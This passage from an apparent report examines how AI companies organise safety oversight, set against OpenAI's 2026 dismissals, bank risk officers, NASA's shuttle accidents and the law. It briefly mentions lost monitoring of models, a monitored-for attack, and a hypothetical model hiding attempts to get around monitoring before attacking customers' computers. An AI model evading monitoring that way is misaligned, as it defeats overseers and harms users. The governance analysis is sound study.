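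But Korbak and colleagues had a good reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. METR had hired him to help with the investigation, and Korbak talked to him through OpenAI's own chat system as well as on Signal. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Rumours also spread inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo. Korbak and colleagues wrote that nobody had raised the rumours with them and that they believed the rumours rested on a mistaken assumption. If OpenAI had a strong case, it could have put the allegation to them before dismissing them.

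Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Associated Press (2026) reported that Balesni wrote that the three had put safety above the company's near-term interests. Neither has published evidence that a manager wanted to punish them for this. OpenAI could also have found a real breach and treated it more harshly because the people involved were inconvenient. To test this, an outsider would need to know how the company treats employees who break the same rules but have not criticised it.

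Three documents would settle much of the dispute: the written policy in force that summer, the permission Balesni says he had, and the investigators' report. The deleted messages may be lost for good, which would prevent OpenAI from proving what they contained and the researchers from using them to clear themselves.

The dismissals can discourage other employees from working with outsiders even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Staff know that three colleagues whose work involved outsiders lost their jobs over sensitive information, but they don't know exactly where the three went wrong, so the safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether. To reduce this fear without revealing anything about the case, OpenAI could publish clear rules, as the three asked. Anthropic's instructions about METR show that such rules can be simple.

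### Has anyone with authority responded?

None of the three bodies the researchers wrote to has published a reply. The 9 October statement came from management, although the researchers had deliberately written to the people who oversee management. The SSC may have looked into the matter privately, but if it did, the staff who are now afraid to speak have no way of knowing that the directors listened.

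On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They sent 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared and with whom, and asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI has not published any answers. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

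Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

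On the day of the House letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitoring system, when run on records of the attack, raised an alarm more than 30 hours in advance. This strongly suggests that better monitoring was worth a delay, though it does not prove that the two employees would have prevented the attack, because they may have had a different system in mind. If the report of the exchange is accurate, this is the clearest known case of technical staff raising a specific safety problem in time, failing to persuade management, and later being proved right.

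No court has ruled on the dismissals, and none of the three has announced a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. However, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Public warnings from staff can therefore become useful evidence against a company even if they change nothing inside it. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

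The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it signed METR as an assessor in November, after METR had hired Greenblatt. Korbak was no longer at OpenAI to argue for wider access, though. The blogger thezvi thinks that, justified or not, the dismissals could make employees wary of speaking to the new assessors.

### When does leaving add pressure?

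A resignation puts more pressure on a company when the person leaving can take something valuable or tell an attentive audience something new. Amodei's group took the skills to build a competitor. Coxon took nothing to a rival, which probably made him more believable, and he spoke when investors, politicians and the public were paying attention to Anthropic. Leike gave the most specific account of a broken promise, but at a time when few people outside the industry cared how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

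When a disagreement is over details that outsiders can't follow, leaving mostly just removes the critic. Decisions such as whether METR can read a certain set of records, or how much computing a safety team gets next month, depend on someone continuing to raise them in meetings, and newspapers are unlikely to cover them individually.

Dismissal gives the company more control over who leaves and when, but it can also make a critic better known. Far more people heard about the monitoring of AI reasoning after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni than when they were writing proposals about it. Their colleagues at OpenAI now have to keep making the case for monitoring inside the company, and the dismissals may have made them less willing to do so.

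### The disagreements nobody hears about

These cases are a biased sample. If 50 researchers object in a year and 45 reach a compromise with their managers, the public may hear only about the five who leave, and conclude that people who object usually lose their jobs. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns became public only because the company had already announced plans for the model. There may be many smaller successes that nobody outside has heard of.

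The bias can also make companies look better than they are. Some people decide an argument isn't worth the trouble and stay silent, and others leave quietly and cite family reasons. A change of job may also be hard to interpret. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to work on AI reasoning. The company said he would still do core safety work, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Outsiders cannot tell whether he had lost an argument, wanted the change or was needed elsewhere.

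Hindsight also distorts the record. The public learned of the two employees' warning about monitoring after a disaster made it newsworthy. Other employees have presumably predicted disasters that never happened, and journalists had no reason to write about them, so the warnings that become public seem more accurate than the average warning a manager hears. AI companies could partly correct this by publishing, without naming anyone, how many safety objections their staff raised each year and how many changed a decision.

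## Should safety staff report to research, to the chief executive or to the board?

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems for the previous two years, left the company. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who already led alignment research, became vice-president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Saachi Jain took Heidecke's job and reports to Glaese.

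Chen wrote that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

He has a point about timing, because a team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can ask for a filter or a delay but cannot change what the training rewarded. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, in Tom's Guide, makes a similar argument for putting safety researchers beside the people who build the models. It also gives the main objection, that a separate safety team can act as a counterweight to colleagues whose job is to make models more capable.

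When safety and research are separate departments, a serious disagreement between their heads goes to their common boss. Glaese can settle the same disagreement herself without telling anyone above her. She may well settle it wisely, since she is an alignment researcher, but OpenAI now depends more on her judgement and has fewer chances to notice if it is wrong.

Glaese reports to Chen, as the newsletter aidatumpoint notes in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. An objection from Jain's staff therefore passes through two research executives before it reaches Sam Altman, unless the Safety Advisory Group takes it up. Earlier in 2026, Altman told staff he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres, according to a report by The Information summarised in Ben's Bites' *Sam Altman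 told staff he has ceded oversight of OpenAI's safety*.

The merger may have changed less than its critics suggest. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. The timing of Heidecke's departure does not show that he left because of the merger.

### Teams that OpenAI closed or split

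OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Altman had created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. The team had no known power over releases, so OpenAI lost an internal advocate more than a check on releases. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam had left the company by August.

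What happened to the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is more important and more disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that it had research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

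Both sides describe much the same arrangement, with a different person in charge of each danger, so their disagreement is partly about whether to call it a team. The Next Web saw a benefit in putting the analysis next to the engineering, because a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together. This could matter for a model whose abilities combine, such as one that can both break into computer systems and improve its own successor. Jain can consider all the risks together, but she also runs the rest of the safety department.

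OpenAI has also changed its head of preparedness often. The company moved Aleksander Madry to other work in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him. By the following spring, Candela had stepped down to become what he described as an intern on a healthcare team, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take the post in February 2026 and moved to work on self-improving AI about five months later. None of the three held the post for a full year. A head of preparedness who has been in the job for five months can run tests, but will probably find it hard to tell a chief scientist or a founder to stop.

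Other safety leaders left around the same time as Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August. Tom's Guide cautions against assuming that they all left over a shared disagreement. But even if every departure had an innocent explanation, OpenAI lost people with the experience and standing to resist a launch.

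### Four ways to organise safety

A reporting line covers who appoints, pays, directs and can dismiss a person, and who reads that person's reports. Most company arrangements are versions of four designs.

OpenAI's safety staff now work inside the research department. Staff in this position see problems early and can fix many of them without asking anyone's permission, but their boss also wants the research to succeed.

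A company can instead appoint a safety executive who reports to the chief executive and has the same rank as the head of research. The safety executive can then argue with the head of research as an equal. But the chief executive still controls the safety executive's career, so the arrangement does little good if the chief executive is the one pushing to move quickly.

Banks often have a chief risk officer, a senior executive who monitors the risks other executives take. A 2014 Federal Reserve rule requires this officer at a large American bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer needs the chief executive's cooperation to get daily information, but must also be able to go to the directors if the chief executive is causing the problem.

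Internal audit is a team of employees who check whether the company's controls work and report what they find to the board. At an AI company, they would check whether staff had run the required tests, whether anyone had changed the pass mark after seeing the results, and how long serious alerts had gone unanswered. Auditors do not manage the risks themselves, so they would not decide whether a new model was safe.

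| Design | Who appoints, pays and dismisses its head | Who receives the reports | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety inside research | The head of research | The head of research, who decides what to pass on | The head of research or the chief executive |
| Separate safety executive | The chief executive | The chief executive, and the board if the rules or the chief executive allow it | The chief executive; the safety executive only if the rules require their approval |
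| Risk officer reporting to the board | The board, usually after consulting the chief executive | The board and the chief executive | The board or the chief executive; the risk officer only if the rules require their approval |
| Internal audit | The board or its audit committee | The board or its audit committee, with copies to management | The board, acting on the findings; auditors have no veto |

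A reporting line does not determine whether someone has a veto. A risk officer who reports to the board may have only the right to complain, while a safety executive under the chief executive could have a veto. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a right of approval, but he also helps lead the research he judges, so he does not fit neatly into any row.

Suppose a safety team that reports to research spots 80% of serious problems, because it sees the work every day, but gets only 60% of those fixed, because its boss has a launch date to meet. The company then fixes 48% of all serious problems (0.8 × 0.6). A separate team that reports to the chief executive or the board might spot only 50% but get 90% of those fixed, or 45% of the total. These numbers are invented, but they show why sensible people disagree about where safety staff should report. If the team inside research could pass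 everything it found to someone with the separate team's standing, the company would fix 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers often combine these designs in a model called the three lines of defence. The people who do the risky work, such as traders, are the first line and must control the risks they create. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they set limits, give advice and challenge the first line. Internal auditors are the third, and they tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

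Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied the model to AI in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would form the first line, and specialists in risk, compliance and ethics would form the second. He thought the model could expose dangers that nobody was responsible for and help directors supervise management. In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), he proposed an audit team independent of senior management that would report directly to the board and could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. He accepted that such a team might not be enough, but saw it as an obvious first step.

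Schuett and colleagues also asked experts what leading AI developers should do, in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023). They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents considered 50 proposals, including a chief risk officer, a risk committee of the board and an internal audit team reporting to the board. All but one of the proposals had majority support, and 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before release.

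The survey shows that these ideas were already respectable in 2023, but it doesn't show whether they work. The researchers chose whom to invite, and respondents could agree with a proposal without giving anything up or having to choose between, for example, a risk officer and ten more safety researchers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, describes a division of duties much like Schuett's. In its model arrangement, the executive who monitors how the company manages severe risks does not also run research or product development. Glaese's combined job would not fit that arrangement, though OpenAI could give the monitoring role to someone else.

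In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord with similar layers of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive reports from both. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the internal team is also supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems.

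The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company has a lot of freedom in how it carries out its promise. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord, and thezvi finds that claim plausible. But those assessors study particular models and tests. An internal audit team would stay after they left and could check whether managers acted on their findings.

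Banks' experience with the three lines model is a reason for AI companies to be cautious about copying it. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money.

### Did stronger risk officers help banks?

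In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied how 372 American banks performed during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

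More conventional signs of good governance, such as having many independent directors, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results. This suggests that even independent directors need someone to tell them about risks.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied the power of the risk function more broadly in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on facts such as whether the risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days of the year.

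Merely appointing a risk officer may do harm. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large American banks and found that banks increased their use of risky new derivatives after appointing a risk officer. They suggest that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk, and that many risk officers saw their job as increasing profits within the rules.

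These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how powerful the risk function was, while Pernell and colleagues studied what happened after a bank created a risk officer post. A weak risk officer may reassure colleagues without restraining them. If the same is true of AI companies, announcing a new head of safety could make researchers a little less careful unless that person has the authority to say no.

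### Challenger and Columbia

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection against human error, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He also thought that rules would not be enough without a more careful culture. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

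NASA is an example of how hard it is to change either the rules or the culture. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters, and recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C). NASA managers on the call objected strongly.

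Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation, and the company approved the launch. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

Lund was a technical leader with authority, and he initially sided with his engineers. He gave way because his job also made him responsible for keeping a customer happy. An executive responsible for both research and safety faces a similar conflict, but may have longer to think than Lund, who had about half an hour.

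The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision had never heard about the engineers' objection. It also found that NASA had placed safety staff at two of its centres under the organisations whose work they were meant to check. It recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one that year.

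The new office did not prevent the loss of Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

The accident investigators found that safety staff had attended the relevant meetings but stayed passive. The headquarters office had direct access to the administrator but little control over the people who did the work, because many of them depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. Managers had also expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

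The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set engineering requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA set one up under its chief engineer, then changed it to work through the directors of its centres, but kept the engineers' reporting line and funding separate from the programmes they checked.

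At a NASA review in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally objected to launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely.

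The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, because risky launches usually succeed. But the system had improved in one important way since 1986, when the people who made the final decision did not know that engineers had objected. In 2006 Griffin heard the objection from two senior officials and took responsibility for rejecting it. An independent reporting line gave the objectors a hearing and left the final decision with the person in charge.

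### How much of this applies to AI companies?

The bank studies show correlations, so an AI company cannot use them to estimate how much safer it would become by changing its reporting lines. Cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. In that case, forcing a reckless bank to appoint the same officer would help less than the difference between banks suggests. Similarly, a chief executive who willingly lets the head of safety report to the board is probably already more careful than most.

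The studies also measured losses to bank shareholders. A board that protects shareholders has a reason to listen to its risk officer about such losses, but much of the harm from a catastrophic AI system would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Even among banks, Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found in *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (2012) that those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the financial crisis. Reporting to the board helps only if the board wants to avoid the harm in question. OpenAI's directors have a legal duty to put the mission first on safety matters, so reporting to the board is more promising there than at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can replace the directors.

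Risk is harder to measure in AI than in banking. A bank's risk officer can show the directors how many borrowers have stopped paying. In August, OpenAI's staff could say only that they could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. When the evidence is this uncertain, a research executive can find a reasonable argument for going ahead, so the safety officer's standing matters more. The difference is one of degree, since many banks' own risk models failed badly in 2008.

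AI companies would also struggle to find enough qualified independent people. Most of those who understand the largest models have worked for one of the developers, hold shares in one or hope to work for one later. Bank regulators, by contrast, can draw on thousands of experienced auditors. NASA's more modest solution is probably more useful here. Its technical authorities were still NASA employees, but they had their own budget and a boss who was not responsible for the launch schedule. An AI company could do the same with some of its existing safety researchers. It would have to be careful about pay, because even a safety officer with a separate budget and boss would have a reason to approve a release that could raise the value of their shares.

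The strongest argument for keeping many safety staff inside research is the speed of AI development. The space shuttle flew only a few times a year, and NASA could hold a long review before each flight. AI developers change their models continually and may release several in a few months. People who are there when problems arise have to find and fix most of them. A director or auditor who tried to approve every change would either delay them all or approve most without reading them.

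This still leaves room for an independent check, but it affects what the check should cover. A small team reporting to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could examine every model that might reach the Critical level, and a few other releases chosen without warning. It could then compare what Jain's staff first wrote with what Glaese, Chen and Altman received. Jain's staff could stay close to the research, and their managers would know that the directors might read the first draft.

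## What does the law require of boards and senior technical staff?

Delaware law requires directors to make an honest effort to learn about the most serious dangers in their business, and requires senior managers to deal with those dangers or report them upward. Neither Delaware law nor the AI rules of California, New York and the European Union give a chief scientist the right to stop a model. The AI rules mostly let companies decide how to divide responsibility for safety and require them to explain the division.

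Delaware law matters most because Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI's operating company are all incorporated there. SpaceX, which owns xAI, reincorporated in Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets a company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3%, before they can sue directors on the company's behalf.

### From Caremark to Boeing

In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. They had to act only on warnings that reached them, so a board could protect itself from liability by hearing few warnings.

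Chancellor William Allen changed this in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure timely, accurate information reaches them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in 2006. According to Laster's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), directors can now be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

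The Delaware Supreme Court gave the first of these rules more force in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a large American ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff. According to a summary on JD Supra, Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on general operations and chose whether to include food safety. The court said the Caremark duty "would be a chimera" if such a system were enough for something so critical to the business. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the directors also could not rely on the company's compliance with food regulations, because compliance did not mean that the board itself was monitoring safety.

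An AI company has a similar weakness if its chief executive decides which test results the directors see. Its lawyers could answer that listeria is a known hazard with a standard test, whereas nobody agrees on how to measure whether a model might escape human control. But that uncertainty hardly excuses the board from asking about the risk.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders sued, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claims against the directors go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). At that stage she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. The shareholders alleged that none of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before regulators grounded it. The D&O Diary (2021)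 reports that the court held the shareholders had also sufficiently alleged that the directors ignored red flags between the two crashes.

Boeing's chief engineer, Greg Hyslop, oversaw the safety of all its products but reported to the chief executive. The head of ethics and compliance reported to both the chief executive and the board's audit committee. The directors had no such regular reporting line from the chief engineer, who knew whether the planes were safe.

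The two sides settled before trial. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety and a new safety organisation that would report to both the chief engineer and that committee. It also promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. The lawsuit was over money, but the settlement also gave Boeing's safety staff the kind of route to the board that safety staff at most AI companies still lack.

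In January 2024, despite the new system, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). The safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the full board had discussed safety at every meeting. Zurn found that the directors knew about many manufacturing problems, but that their reports contained no warning of continuing lawbreaking or serious harm to the company.

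OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, so shareholders would struggle to argue that either board had no system at all for overseeing safety. Courts do not usually judge how good such a system is. Boeing's directors won their case even though much of what they read had nothing to do with the cause of the blowout. Boeing's management now aims to tell the board or its safety committee about a significant incident within 24 hours. AI companies could usefully copy this practice, because a model can do a lot of damage before the next board meeting.

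### Officers and red flags

In 2023, a Delaware court expressly held for the first time that officers, as well as directors, have a duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster made the ruling in a case about David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders accused Fairhurst of ignoring a culture of sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself.

Laster reasoned that part-time directors depend on officers for information and that officers are better placed to spot trouble. An officer must therefore try in good faith to set up a system for gathering information in their own area. They must also either deal with red flags there or report them to a more senior officer or the board. An officer may have to report an especially serious red flag even if it is in someone else's area.

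Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor, criticized this rule as an "arguably unprecedented jump" in a 2023 paper for the Washington Legal Foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court, which is above Laster's court, could reject or narrow it. But the duty itself is hard to object to because, as Laster pointed out, no board would keep an officer who announced that reporting serious problems was not part of the job.

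### If a chief scientist says nothing

Suppose tests show that a new model has been hiding its attempts to get around the company's monitoring. The chief scientist believes the results but tells nobody, because the company is about to sell shares. The model later attacks customers' computers, and the company pays those customers billions of dollars.

On Laster's reasoning, the company would have a good claim against the chief scientist, because he knew about a danger in his own area and neither dealt with it nor reported it. His motive would help prove bad faith, which Laster requires for this kind of liability.

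If the chief scientist honestly thought the test was faulty, the claim would probably fail, even if most of his colleagues would have disagreed. He could still be liable under an older rule that treats officers as agents who must tell the company facts it would want to know. In *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), the court said that gross negligence could be enough to make an officer liable for failing to share information. That standard is also hard to meet, because gross negligence in Delaware means something close to recklessness.

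If the chief scientist told only the chief executive, he would probably have done his duty in an ordinary case, because Laster lets officers report to a more senior officer. This is the law's biggest gap in keeping directors informed, because a chief executive who wants to release the model can withhold the warning from the board.

The position changes if the chief executive is part of the wrongdoing. In a 2009 case about the insurer AIG, the court said that two senior executives should have told the independent directors about frauds that also involved the chief executive. Both men were directors themselves, so the case doesn't settle what an officer without a board seat must do. But a chief scientist who knew that his boss was lying to the board about a safety test would be unwise to raise it only with his boss.

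A federal appeals court considered an even closer case in 2005, after the airline Tower Air went bankrupt. The company's director of safety had told its officers about poor aircraft maintenance, and they allegedly did nothing. The court let the claim against them proceed, writing that "Lives are on the line." But it was "less sure" that failing to tell the directors was itself a breach, so the officers' clearest duty was to fix the planes.

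It is also uncertain whether every chief scientist counts as an officer. The Delaware statute that gives the state's courts jurisdiction over officers lists posts such as president, chief executive, finance chief and chief legal officer, but not chief scientist. It also covers executives named in a company's regulatory filings as among its best paid, and anyone who agrees in writing to be covered. Now that Anthropic is listed, the statute could cover Jared Kaplan if the company's filings name him among its best-paid executives. A chief scientist not covered by the statute would still owe duties as an employee, but the company might have to sue in another state.

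Laster could have made officers easier to sue, since they work full time, know more than directors and are paid much more. He chose a test that is harder for plaintiffs to meet, partly because judges find it easy to condemn a decision once they know how it ended, and because fear of being ruined by a lawsuit could keep good people out of these jobs. Hindsight is a particular concern in AI, because researchers see many alarming test results that turn out to mean little. If any of these results could lead to a lawsuit, researchers might send directors so many warnings that nobody would notice the important one, or they might stop writing things down.

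### Why these claims usually fail

Even a strong claim may never reach trial, because it belongs to the company and the board decides whether to pursue it. Shareholders can take over the claim only if they show that the board wrongly refused to sue, or that too many directors cannot consider impartially whether to sue, for example because they face a serious risk of liability themselves.

This rule protected Fairhurst. Five weeks after recognising the new duty, Laster dismissed the case against McDonald's directors and former officers, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The shareholders had no viable claim against the directors, so the directors could decide whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst. Duane Morris (2023) also says the rule protected him. In the 2021 Boeing case, the shareholders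 could sue the board but not Hyslop or the other officers, because they had not shown that the board was incapable of suing the officers.

A board has reasons not to sue a chief scientist, since the case would expose what the directors had known and could persuade other researchers to leave. Segway, the scooter maker, sued its former president for ignoring warning signs in the business and lost in December 2023. The court said that the oversight duty did not cover ordinary business problems. A bankruptcy trustee would be freer to sue than the shareholders or the board, but could do so only after the company had failed.

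Directors are also protected when they rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them. Delaware's company law extends this protection to reports from board committees and from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within the expert's competence. Directors who relied on an assurance from OpenAI's head of safety systems that a safeguard worked could lose this protection if they had good reason to doubt her, such as a written objection from her own staff.

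This is fair to directors, who could not do the job otherwise, and it encourages them to consult people who know more than they do. It also means that directors can avoid liability when they rely on a well-written but misleading report, though Laster noted that an officer may still be liable.

The protection may be weaker for a director who is an expert. In 2004 a Delaware court held a director with unusual financial knowledge liable for supporting an unfair share price, but not other directors who had relied on the company's advisers. A similar argument could apply to an AI researcher on a company's board who accepted a safety test they should have known was worthless. That would make expert directors more careful, but could also make them harder to recruit.

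### Who can enforce a public benefit?

The Caremark duty protects the company and its shareholders. If a model harmed a million people but cost its developer nothing, those people could not sue the directors for breaching it.

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider the public as well as shareholders, but this does not fill the gap, because under Delaware's statute they owe no duty to the public on that account. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests. In an unlisted company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which only very large investors could do at a company as valuable as OpenAI. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, they would need about 18,000 shares between them.

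Such a group could afford to sue, but would probably lose. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgement would approve. Releasing a risky model because less careful rivals would otherwise lead the field could easily pass that test. The PBC form therefore does more to protect directors who choose caution than to make other directors cautious. OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general are stronger in this respect, because public officials negotiated them and can act on them.

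### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could meet this requirement by describing a powerful chief scientist, a committee or a chief executive who decides everything.

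SB 53 strengthens the Delaware duties because courts are more willing to blame directors for ignoring lawbreaking than for taking a business risk. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy might have broken no law. Now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a published framework. The fine is tiny for these companies, but an officer who knows that staff skipped a required test now has evidence of illegality, which is a much clearer red flag.

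The act also bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

This protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a chief scientist who only designs new models might not qualify. A general worry that the industry is moving too fast would not count as a specific danger. Employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate the problem. The list does not include outside researchers, so the act would probably not protect contact like that between OpenAI's three dismissed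 researchers and Ryan Greenblatt.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, share its reports with officers and directors every quarter, and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. A report that accuses an officer or director does not have to be shared with that person. Of the requirements in American law, this one comes closest to giving technical staff a right to reach the board. But a report can take three months to reach the directors, and they do not have to act on it.

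### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance. Legislators passed a stricter version in June 2025, which required companies to make senior staff responsible for compliance and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of that version with language from California's law.

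The act has no whistleblower section. This omission is less serious because New York's general labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But that law does not require a company to pass anonymous reports to its directors.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual safety audits from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the audits among state measures prompted partly by growing concern about AI safety. An audit could reveal that managers had overruled their safety staff in breach of the company's own rules. But it would not give those staff a veto, and it may take place long after a model's release. Crowell & Moring also report that California has passed laws to validate AI auditors, which could help Illinois if they stop companies from simply choosing the most lenient auditor.

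### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the most detail on how a company should organise itself. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under the act since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the act.

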